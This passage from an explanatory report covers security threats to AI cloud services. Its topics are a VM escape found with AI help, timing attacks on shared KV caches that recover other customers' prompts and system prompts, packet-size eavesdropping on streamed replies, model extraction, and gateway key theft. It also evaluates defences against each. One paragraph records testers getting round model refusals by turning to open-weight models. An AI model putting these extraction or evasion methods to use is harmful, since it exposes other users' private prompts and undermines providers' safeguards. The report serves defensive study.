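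Another likely reason is that software flaws can take less time and preparation to exploit, so an attacker with both options would normally try the software flaw first. L1TF Reloaded needed expert preparation and then about 14 hours per key, while the SemiAnalysis testers built an attack that ran commands on another tenant's systems in an afternoon. PwnEscape also leaked data much faster than L1TF Reloaded. A guest that sent 1,000 suitable packets per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, would receive about 32,000 bytes of host memory each second, compared with about one byte for L1TF Reloaded.

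That preference depends on the provider leaving software flaws unpatched. If a provider patches quickly and configures its networks well, side channels may be among the few options left to a capable attacker.

### What AI-assisted bug finding has changed

Yibelo's team found PwnEscape within three days of taking up Vercel's challenge, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main tool for analysing the code. The researchers chose what to investigate and decided what counted as evidence. They wanted to know whether the kernel might change part of a packet after basing a security decision on it. They used the model to read source code, explore possible attacks and challenge assumptions, while a separate program tracked ideas and failed experiments. They then tested promising findings on real kernels. Wallen reports in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* that the discovery earned a $50,000 reward.

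Human reviewers had missed the flaw for about 18 years, which suggests that AI can make searches of old, familiar code much more productive. But the team had already found another KVM escape, and nobody ran the same search without AI, so it's unclear how much of the speed came from the model and how much from the researchers' experience.

AI developers are finding such flaws too. Anthropic said it had exploited a flaw in Linux's networking code to run commands as administrator on servers that use Multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes.

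Counts of published flaws have changed less dramatically. Nanos and colleagues found no clear increase in the number of flaws reported per quarter in Kubernetes, Docker, NVIDIA's GPU driver and other software that AI clouds use. The Linux kernel's numbers were mixed, with June 2026 close to the long-term median and August on course for a record. Reported flaws rose significantly among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI, compared with similar organisations outside it. However, the researchers ran many comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance, and members may have been especially keen to publicise their fixes.

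Published counts could also miss much of the effect if people can't review reports as fast as AI produces them. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, writes that GitHub split its bug bounty programme into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated submissions. The Linux kernel's developers had documented their threat model for a similar reason.

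AI also helps people turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack. The SemiAnalysis testers did this by combining their own programming with open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused their security questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped for a while before it started refusing too. Such refusals can slow legitimate testers, but an attacker can use an open-weight model with fewer restrictions.

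Keeping a bug secret may now give providers less time to patch it before someone attacks. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, argues that it is pointless to keep bugs found with AI on a private list, because other people with the same tools will find them too. Only a handful of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested had an automated system for tracking security announcements, while most relied on a fixed patching cycle of a month or longer.

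## What can one customer of a shared language model learn about another's prompts?

Suppose the clinic stops running its own model and drafts its letters through an AI company's online service. The company's other customers can't run code on its GPUs. But if the server reuses stored work from one customer's request to answer another's, a customer can test whether someone else recently sent a particular text, such as a request for a letter about a named patient's HIV test. In some set-ups, the customer can also recover parts of a prompt they didn't know. Neither attack requires intercepting network traffic or a bug that mixes up customers' data.

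### Why a familiar beginning saves time

A language model must process the whole prompt before producing the first token of its reply. For each token in the prompt, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can calculate the keys and values for those tokens once, store them in its KV cache and use them for both prompts.

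The match has to start at the first token, so "Write a letter to Anna Berg" and "Please write a letter to Anna Berg" have no matching prefix.

To find matches quickly, the serving program vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block using the block's own tokens and the label of the block before:

h₀ = H(tokens 1–16)
h₁ = H(h₀, tokens 17–32)
h₂ = H(h₁, tokens 33–48)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that practically no other input produces. Each label depends on the entire prompt up to that point. The server looks up the labels in order until it reaches one it hasn't stored, then processes the rest of the prompt. If a new 100-token prompt has the same first 40 tokens as a stored one, vLLM reuses two 16-token blocks and processes the other 68 tokens. SGLang, another serving program, can match token by token and would reuse all 40.

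A match is called a hit, and the lack of one is called a miss. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference in processing time for a model with 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Processing one token takes about 14 billion operations, and the GPU can do 312 trillion per second, so a miss takes at least 0.045 milliseconds per token. On a hit, loading the stored numbers takes less than a hundredth of that time.

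These small savings add up over a long text. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) found that the first token of a response took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the prompt's first 2,119 tokens, and 32.8 milliseconds when they were already in the cache. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion weights.

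### Testing one guessed text

A remote customer can use this gap for a reuse-based attack by sending a guessed text and timing how long the first token of the reply takes to arrive. If it arrives quickly, that suggests someone sent the same text recently.

The attacker's own guess enters the cache, so sending the same guess again would produce a hit even if nobody else had ever sent that text. To repeat the test, the attacker must first evict the guess from the cache. In Song and colleagues' tests on SGLang, 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each did this in about five seconds. These requests also evicted the victim's text, so the attacker then had to wait for the victim to send it again.

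Confirming a guess is far easier than recovering an unknown prompt. Addagada considers a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, for which an unknown block of 16 tokens has 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible contents. But if the attacker knows that an application always sends "Show transactions for account … in …", only the account number and the month are unknown. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and testing one account for one month takes a single request. Larger blocks make unknown text harder to recover, but they don't prevent an attacker from testing a specific guess.

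Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents using DeepSeek's commercial service and sent all users' requests through one developer account. An attacker who used the application could tell with 89% accuracy which of 200 known long documents another user had uploaded, with false alarms in 5% of cases. A law firm's rivals might learn of a planned merger from which document the firm uploaded, even if the document was public.

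A hit doesn't identify the sender unless the prompt's text does. For example, someone who correctly guesses "a letter to Anna Berg about her HIV test" learns something about Anna Berg, but not which clinic wrote to her.

### Recovering text the attacker didn't know

An attacker can recover an unknown prompt by guessing a small piece, checking for a hit, and then guessing the next piece. Three research teams have demonstrated versions of this.

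*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that exploits the order in which SGLang served waiting requests. SGLang gave priority to requests with the longest match in the cache. The attacker sent candidates for the next token of another user's prompt among dummy requests, and SGLang served a correct candidate ahead of the others. When the attacker knew the prompt's template, the attack took 60 requests to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. According to Sun and Xiao, SGLang now serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes this signal but not the difference in timing between cached and uncached prompts.

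Song and colleagues' EarlyBird attack targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. The attacker could put these instructions back in the cache at any time by using the chatbot. A second language model, trained on similar instructions, proposed likely next tokens. For each guess, the attacker timed ten requests with the guessed token and ten with a token that was almost certainly wrong. Finding a token took 5.6 guesses on average, or about 111 requests.

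In *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attacker worked through a medical form field by field. The attacker knew the template and had learned from thousands of similar records which diseases and symptoms tend to occur together. The attacker had five minutes and could send 5,000 requests per minute, roughly in line with real services' cache lifetimes and rate limits.

| Attack | Server and model | What the attacker knew | Result |
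|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | SGLang, Llama 2 13B | The template | All or part of the input recovered in 99% of cases |
| PromptPeek | SGLang, Llama 2 13B | Neither template nor input | 95% success |
| EarlyBird | SGLang, Llama 3.1 70B | Similar system prompts | 89% accuracy per token, but usually only the first few tokens |
| InputSnatch | vLLM, Llama 2 70B | The template and similar records | Disease recovered in 62% of cases, the whole form in at most 12.5% |

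These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which attack is best. EarlyBird recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens per prompt even in the more successful half of its 200 test prompts, so its 89% does not mean near-complete recovery. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. InputSnatch owed much of its success to predictable data. Guessing values at random from the training records, without learning how the fields were related, still found the disease in 45.5% of cases.

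Some services have a semantic cache, which stores replies and returns them when someone asks a similar question. A stored reply arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds, so a fast response can suggest to an attacker that another customer asked something similar, even if the attacker doesn't know the exact words. With five test questions, Song and colleagues detected 95.4% of requests that linked a particular name to a particular illness. About 15% of requests with the same name but a different illness also tested positive, so a positive result could easily be wrong about the diagnosis.

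### Following the saved time

Sun and Xiao's attack still works if the server delays its reply to a cache hit until a miss would have finished, because the attacker times the requests queued behind the hit instead.

Common serving programs work in back-to-back steps. In each step, the server takes waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, 2,048 in Sun and Xiao's main experiments. If a cache hit lets the server skip 1,024 tokens, every request further back in the queue moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. On an otherwise idle server running a Llama model with 8 billion weights, all 16 requests behind a 1,024-token hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

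An attacker can magnify a much smaller saving. Suppose they want to test a 16-token text. They first send a long request that keeps the server busy for two steps, so later requests have to queue. They then send the probe, which consists of the guessed text and 500 random tokens. After that, they send a request called a listener, which has 1,548 random tokens and asks for a one-token reply.

| | Tokens left to process in the probe | Tokens in the listener | Total | Steps needed |
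|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 500 | 1,548 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Miss | 516 | 1,548 | 2,064 | 2 |

After a miss, the listener's last 16 tokens don't fit and have to wait for another step. In Sun and Xiao's tests of this method, the listener's reply came about 153 milliseconds after the reply to the first request when the probe hit, and 304 to 309 milliseconds after when it missed. The attacker doesn't need to look at the reply to the probe.

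Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "yes" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "yes" when it is not. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. For a 16-token hit on an idle server, timing the probe's own reply gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing listeners gave about 0.99.

On a busy server, other customers' requests take up part of each step. The attacker therefore sends groups of listeners before and after the probe. Replies from the same step arrive together, so the attacker can count steps instead of measuring exact delays. Sun and Xiao tested this while replaying traffic recorded on Microsoft's cloud. At loads up to half of the server's capacity, a single probe detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. In an earlier run, the advantage for 256-token texts was as low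 as 0.50 because there were too few requests at the end to keep the last step full.

A positive answer can be unreliable even when the attacker's advantage is high. In these tests, the attacker wrongly reported a hit in 1 of 782 trials, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.61%. At that rate, if one in 1,000 guessed texts is in the cache, a positive answer has a 14% chance of being right.

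### How other traffic interferes

The attack works most reliably if no other customer's request enters the queue among the attacker's. If such requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per second, the probability of a quiet window of w seconds is

P = e^(−λw)

The shortest possible window in Sun and Xiao's main set-up was about 0.022 seconds. With that window, P stays above 0.8 only if λ is below ln(1/0.8) ÷ 0.022, or about 10.1 requests per second. At 30 requests per second, P falls to about 0.52.

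The window is this short only if all the attacker's requests arrive at once. Testing a 1,024-token text takes 51 requests in the window. Sending them at 655 per second lengthens the window to about 98 milliseconds. P is then 0.8 at only 2.27 other requests per second, half of the server's capacity.

Traffic of 10.1 requests per second does not guarantee safety, because an unexpected request usually doesn't change the attacker's answer. When other customers' requests were short, Sun and Xiao could still detect 4,096-token texts without error at 80 requests per second, although they ran few trials at each rate.

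In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) studied the older method of timing the probe itself on a vLLM server with real users. The ratio of the timing gap between hits and misses to the ordinary variation in timing fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests in the background. Adding more programs made no clear further difference. A randomly chosen hit looked faster than a randomly chosen miss 65% of the time without extra requests. This fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when extra requests ran during about 61% of each probe.

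A server using two GPUs showed a similar drop, from 3.4 to 0.5. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because SGLang had to share its GPU with the live vLLM service. Abu Bakar doesn't recommend relying on traffic for protection, since cache hits still save time and an attacker can average several attempts.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Sun and Xiao also found that the probe's own timing was almost useless for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. The time saving remained, but random delays hid it from someone who timed only the probe. Counting steps among the listeners removed most of that noise. Abu Bakar's results are therefore good evidence that quiet laboratory tests overstate how well the older attacks work, but not that a busy server is safe.

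At higher loads, the attack failed mainly when the server had already deleted the victim's text to free memory. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. Using several servers also weakens the attack, if the provider distributes requests without regard to what each server has stored. When requests rotated among four servers, one probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. However, honest customers miss their savings just as often, and an attacker who probed every server had an advantage of 0.34 to 0.41. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial services, where the step size and distribution of requests could make the attack harder or easier.

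### Giving each customer a separate cache

A provider can stop all of these attacks on the KV cache by including a secret value, called a salt, in the first label:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens 1–16)

Each customer has a different salt, which changes the first label. Every later label depends on the one before, so those change too. If the clinic and a stranger send identical prompts, the server gives them different labels and processes each prompt from the beginning. The stranger may still notice that the server is busy, but not which words it is processing. A semantic cache looks for similar meanings instead of identical labels, so the provider has to search each customer's stored questions separately.

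Salting lets customers reuse their own cached text but not anyone else's. The resulting slowdown depends on how much different customers' prompts overlap. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of text reusable between users ranged from about 9% in a collection of long chats to 63% in a set of prompts for common tasks. Fully separating users' caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3 to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

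Addagada proposes a faster version as part of a defence called KVGov. Customers of the same application often start with the same long instructions, so the server could share those and add the salt only where the prompts begin to differ. For 2,000 tokens of shared instructions followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 without any cache and 32.8 with full sharing. This version would therefore keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Addagada calculated these figures from measured times, but nobody has built and timed this version.

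Addagada argues that salting the shared part would protect nothing, because that part is the same for everyone. This is true if an application has only one set of instructions. If it has separate instructions for cancer referrals and flu vaccinations, an attacker can find out that someone recently used the cancer instructions. Whoever decides where private text begins therefore needs to know what the instructions would reveal.

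### Defences that keep some sharing

SafeKV, the system by Chu and colleagues, initially treats all text as private. Programs then check it for personal information in the background and allow sharing if they find none. If an entry later attracts suspicious traffic, SafeKV makes it private again. These checks can miss text that looks harmless but is sensitive in context. For example, a public guide to HIV treatment contains no personal information, but a clinic may not want others to know that somebody just asked a model to summarise it for a patient.

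CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer first sent each block. When another customer first reuses a block, the server allows it but flags the block and restricts later reuse. This hinders an attacker who has to build a prompt piece by piece, but one who is testing a complete guess needs only the first hit. Sun and Xiao detected that hit with an advantage of about 0.98. They could also detect the flags, because a flagged block changes how much of a later request the server can reuse. Before this test, they fixed a bug in the public code that left old flags in place.

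CacheSolidarity also turns its protection on only when hits and misses take noticeably different times. Pennas and colleagues found that heavy traffic hides this difference. But listeners can still reveal a hit when traffic hides the difference in the probe's own timing, so the protection could be off when an attacker can still succeed. Sun and Xiao kept the protection on throughout their tests because the public code doesn't include the mechanism that turns it on and off.

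Random delays have to be much longer than the time they hide. Suppose the attacker compares k listeners before the probe with k after it. If a miss delays the later group by s and the server adds random delays averaging μ, Sun and Xiao prove that the advantage is at least

1 − e^(−ks/2μ)

if the delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, and the server's own timing noise is negligible. With eight listeners on each side and a shift of 69 milliseconds, keeping the advantage below 0.1 would require an average delay of about 2.6 seconds. The provider would be adding seconds to every reply to hide a saving of less than a tenth of a second. Against a simpler attacker, who just averaged the listeners' times, delays of 9 to 16 times the shift were enough in tests.

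*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tries to delay only suspicious requests. An attacker recovering a prompt has to try many continuations of the same beginning, while ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts these attempts and, after a certain number, delays the whole reply so that a hit looks like a miss. This reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing. Mirage doesn't claim to hide anything during the first few attempts, so an attacker with one good guess may still succeed.

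Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it appears vulnerable to their attack even after the delays begin. While Mirage holds back a reply, the GPU keeps processing other requests at full speed. This makes Mirage efficient, but it also lets requests behind a hit still move forward.

| Defence | Reported performance | What an attacker can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| One salt per customer | First token up to 38.9% later than with full sharing | Nothing about the wording of other customers' prompts |
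| KVGov, salt after the shared instructions | About 93% of the benefit kept, by estimate | Whether someone used particular instructions |
| SafeKV | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Whether someone sent a text that the checks cleared |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% less delay than separate caches | Whether someone sent a complete guessed text |
| Random delay | Full GPU savings, but slower replies | The same, unless delays are many times the saving |
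| Mirage | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches | The result of early guesses, and probably later ones through listeners |

### Why customers cannot have both the savings and full secrecy

Any faster reply that a customer gets from someone else's text is also a sign that someone else sent it. Sun and Xiao turned this observation into a theorem. Let ε be the largest advantage that any customer within normal rate limits can get when testing for another customer's text. Suppose k other customers have sent a certain text. Now imagine replacing it with random text in one customer's requests after another. Each replacement changes what you can observe, measured as a difference in probabilities, by at most ε. All k replacements together change it by at most kε. After the last one, there is nothing left for you to reuse, so you have lost the entire benefit. If the benefit can range over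 R, it was therefore at most

R × k × ε

on average. For example, suppose the service abandons any request after one second, so that R is one second. If ten others have sent a text and ε is 0.001, having their copies in the cache can save you at most 10 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, it saves you nothing.

The bound is strict for text that few people have sent, which is often the most private. With 1,000 other senders, the same formula allows a saving of a full second, so it rules out nothing. A provider might therefore be able to share very common text with little leakage, but would still have to find a safe way to do it.

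The theorem covers only customers who stay within the rate limits assumed for the attacker. Sun and Xiao leave open whether heavier users could benefit without leaking anything to the rest. It assumes that the attacker can't use a victim's account, that the victims' replies have fixed lengths, and that what the replies say doesn't affect the length or timing of the victims' later requests. The time a step takes must also depend on the amount of text and not on its meaning, so the theorem doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, although the attack worked on one.

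A provider could still skip the repeated work but hold each reply until it would have been ready without sharing, leaving the GPU idle in between, which could save electricity. However, the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a small safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. In an example with a constantly busy server, Sun and Xiao calculate that these margins would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

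### What providers do by default

Large providers now mostly keep customers' caches apart. According to Sun and Xiao, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks AI stated in their October 2026 documentation that they share caches only within an organisation, workspace or account. Fireworks gives timing attacks as a reason. Sun and Xiao did not test the companies' claims.

We know less about how common it used to be for services to share a cache between customers. In August 2024, Song and colleagues detected prompt caching at 7 of 11 services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, by repeating their own requests. That test could not show whether different customers shared a cache, but a later audit that they cite found sharing across organisations.

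Anyone who runs vLLM for several groups has to set up the separation themselves, because vLLM calculates labels from the text alone unless a request includes a salt. A hospital that runs one server for all its departments could use a different salt for each department.

Separation by account also does not protect people who share an account. Many applications and resellers send all their customers' requests through a single account, as in the DeepSeek experiment, and Sun and Xiao report that some resellers' systems merge customers' identities this way. If the clinic uses a letter-writing tool from a software company, the model provider may see only the software company's account. The clinic could then share a cache with every other clinic that uses the tool. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept a separate isolation key for each end customer. The software company would have to supply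 these keys because only it knows who those customers are.

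## What else can leak through an AI service's interface?

A separate cache for each customer stops strangers from testing guesses about the clinic's prompts. It does not stop an eavesdropper on the clinic's network connection, a competitor who copies the model through its answers, or an intruder who breaks into the serving program or steals customers' keys to the service. These attackers all start from outside the machine, so giving the clinic its own processor or GPU would not stop them either.

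### Timing a key from another building

A server's reply times can reveal its private key. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, used them to extract a 1,024-bit RSA key from a web server in another building on their campus, with about a million requests over two hours. Many people had believed that a busy server's reply times were too noisy for this.

The attacker was trying to find q, one of the two secret prime numbers used to make the key. A visitor who opens an encrypted connection sends the server a number to decrypt. The server's encryption library, OpenSSL, took a different amount of time depending on whether that number was just below or just above q, so the attacker could search for q one binary digit at a time.

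An attacker who knows the first few binary digits of q can find the next one by comparing how long the server takes to decrypt two numbers. The first number is the known digits followed by zeros, and the second is the same except that the next digit is 1. If q lies between them, the decryption times differ noticeably and the digit is 0. If q is larger than both, the times are similar and the digit is 1. Once the attacker has half of q's 512 digits, they can compute the rest with a known mathematical method. The attack takes roughly 4,000 requests per digit.

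The attack also defeats a common use of virtual machines. An administrator may keep the key in a separate virtual machine so that an intruder in the web server cannot read it. But the web server still has to send that machine numbers to decrypt, and an intruder can extract the key by timing the responses. Blinding prevents this by combining each number with a fresh random value before decryption. OpenSSL offered blinding, but common applications left it off.

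### What packet sizes reveal

Encryption hides what a packet contains, but not its size or when it passes. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record both. This matters for language models because most chatbots stream their replies, sending text as the model produces it. With the encryption that websites normally use,

encrypted size = original size + a constant

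*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot sent each token in its own packet with 102 bytes of fixed information. DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which would produce packets of 107 and 109 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 102 from each size learns that a five-letter token came before a seven-letter one.

Many tokens have five letters, but far fewer sentences match a long sequence of token lengths. In 2024, researchers used a language model to reconstruct text from such sequences. They recovered 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

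This eavesdropper fits none of the four attacker levels. They don't have to send anything to the victim's service during the attack, but they can see traffic that other customers cannot. They need an ordinary account beforehand to record examples of what different conversations look like.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak*, by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft (2025), tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise conversations on one chosen topic. The researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to the questions so that prompt caching would not affect the results. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on 20 wordings that were not used in training.

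The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and at least 71% for the others. For most models, packet sizes revealed more than timing did.

For those 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20% of money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if a classifier had correctly ignored all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, a classifier that caught 20% of the money-laundering conversations would average 2.6 false alarms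 and 0.2 correct detections per 10,000 conversations, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Microsoft (2025) also cautions that the precision figures are projections.

A topic's rarity protects people much less if the eavesdropper is watching only one of them. If one in ten of the clinic's prompts were on the target topic, about 99% of the flags would be correct at the same false-alarm rate. However, the clinic's other prompts would also be about patients, so the two groups would probably be harder for a classifier to distinguish than questions about money laundering and rainbows. *SkillWatermark* (2026) makes the related criticism that these classifiers depend on training data that includes the victim's kind of prompt.

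### Where padding helps and where it stops

OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to do so or never answered. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, its padding is on by default, but customers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

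McDonald and Bar Or tested padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, a model that leaked a lot and resisted the defences unusually well.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data to send |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

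Microsoft concluded that padding had reduced the attack to a level that was no longer a practical risk. A score of 92.9% is compatible with this conclusion because the target topic was far more common in the tests than in ordinary traffic, where even a small rise in the false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The conclusion is less reassuring for a clinic that someone is specifically watching.

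Padding also protects only the connection it is applied to. Suppose the clinic uses a software company's letter-writing tool, which uses OpenAI's model. OpenAI can pad the replies it sends to the software company, but the company's server may forward the text to the clinic's browser one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common set-ups and found full padding and batching in only one, the AI companies' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

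In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an eavesdropper had to identify which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. The success rate was 73% on a direct connection to GPT-4o, which sent about two tokens per packet, and 92% on a third-party chatbot built on a GPT model. The researchers also reconstructed whole conversations, recovering about 70% of the information on average. They published these results in October 2025, so some of the services may have changed since.

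In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on their own server, so their results show what streaming can reveal but not how well commercial providers' defences work. A classifier used the replies alone to sort prompts outside its training data into six kinds of request, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

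The researchers also studied teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. They could identify the task from just one agent's traffic 66.5 to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Hiding one property of the traffic may offer little protection. A classifier that identified which model was answering did just as well without packet sizes or without timing, because the pattern of bursts contained much of the same information.

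A customer can avoid most of this leakage by asking for the whole reply at once. An eavesdropper then sees only the reply's total size and how long it took, but the user has to wait for the model to finish. Microsoft recommends this to people with privacy concerns, along with using a virtual private network (VPN). A dedicated GPU would not help, because the reply would still travel over the same network in the same kinds of packets.

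### Copying a model through its answers

The provider's model is also an asset, and a customer may be able to copy part of it with nothing more than service access. At the end of its calculation for each token, a language model has a list x of h numbers. It multiplies this by a large table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × x

A model may score 50,000 tokens, but if its hidden dimension h is 1,024, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 lists. An attacker who collects 2,000 lists of scores will find that only 1,024 are linearly independent, which reveals h. The same calculation recovers the output matrix W, except that the attacker cannot tell which of many equivalent coordinate systems the model uses.

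In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to extract the whole final table of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They confirmed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its table would cost less than $2,000.

The attack copied only the last layer, so it did not give the researchers a working model. It relied on interfaces that revealed the probabilities of some tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

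Distillation requires only the text of the replies. A competitor sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities, although this does not reveal the original's weights. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models.

Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because each request may look like ordinary use and most of the evidence is in the provider's records. Per-account limits do little against a competitor with many accounts. Stronger isolation between customers has no effect on either kind of copying, because the attacker uses only replies the service is designed to send.

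### When one program handles everyone's prompts

In 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, attribute this to a bug in a caching system, which OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix. The users saw the chats through ordinary use of the service, without attacking it.

Shi and colleagues showed how an attacker could cause a similar mix-up on purpose. They used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to run their own code inside the serving program, then changed the part that tells the GPU which blocks of the KV cache belong to which request. As a result, the GPU used the first customer's stored context to answer everyone. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply that greeted Alice.

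The GPU was running its usual code on the wrong customer's data, so a check for malicious GPU programs would have found nothing. Putting the server in its own virtual machine or GPU partition would not have helped either, because the server was meant to process both users' prompts.

Shi and colleagues built their defence, GIFT, on the assumption that an attacker may take over the serving program. A much smaller program, the monitor, runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software allowed to use the GPUs. The clinic's device splits a prompt into tokens and encrypts each with a key that only the clinic and the monitor have. The serving program can still put requests in order and group them into batches without reading them. The monitor decrypts the tokens just before they go to the GPU and encrypts the reply with the clinic's key before handing it back.

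The monitor also records which customer owns each part of the GPU's memory, because encryption alone would not stop the GPU from mixing two customers' data. A single GPU job often processes several customers' data in a batch, so before each job the monitor checks that every part of the output will depend on only one customer's data and the model's weights. It then records that customer as the part's owner. In the attack on Alice, the serving program would submit a job that combined Bob's request with Alice's stored context, and the monitor would block it.

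Tracking every number this way would be far too slow. But each customer's data usually sits together in memory, and Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how data moves through 29 common types of GPU job. In their example, for a job that processes B rows of H numbers each, conventional tracking would take 7 × B × H steps, while GIFT takes 2 × B + 1. With 32 rows of 5,120 numbers, GIFT takes 65 steps instead of more than a million. The monitor runs these steps on the main processor while the GPU is busy with earlier jobs.

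GIFT-CC, a stronger version, puts the monitor and the GPU's work inside a trusted execution environment, so customers don't have to trust the provider's operating system or hypervisor. The table shows the largest loss of throughput compared with an unprotected server. DistServe is another serving program. In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens for the main model to check.

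| Version | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | Up to 10.7% across the tests | Up to 10.7% across the tests |

Most of GIFT-CC's overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 2.4% compared with a server that already ran in a trusted execution environment.

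GIFT allows only one owner for each piece of private data, so customers cannot share cached prompts. The figures above may not reflect the effect of this restriction, because Shi and colleagues do not list prompt reuse between requests among their test servers' features. A service that relies heavily on such reuse could lose more performance than the figures suggest.

GIFT also assumes that the serving program never needs to change customers' text. A service that edits prompts on its main processors would have to move that work into the monitor. People still have to help write the rules for each new type of GPU job. If they cannot see the job's code, they have to infer the rule from samples and may miss a leak. Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, denial of service and wrong answers from their threat model, so GIFT would not, for instance, hide the length of the clinic's replies from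 an eavesdropper.

### Stealing keys from a gateway

Many organisations reach AI models through a gateway, a program that passes requests from their applications to one or more providers. The gateway holds the secret keys that identify the organisation to each provider, and may issue its own "virtual" keys to teams or customers. Someone who breaks into the gateway may therefore gain the same access as many of its users at once.

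In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three AI software products: LiteLLM, a gateway; RAGFlow, which supplies models with passages from an organisation's documents; and Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. In each case, the intruders probably got in through an interface they could reach over the network.

| Software | Likely way in | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
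| LiteLLM | Two flaws that together let an outsider run commands without logging in | Collected provider keys and virtual keys, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency |
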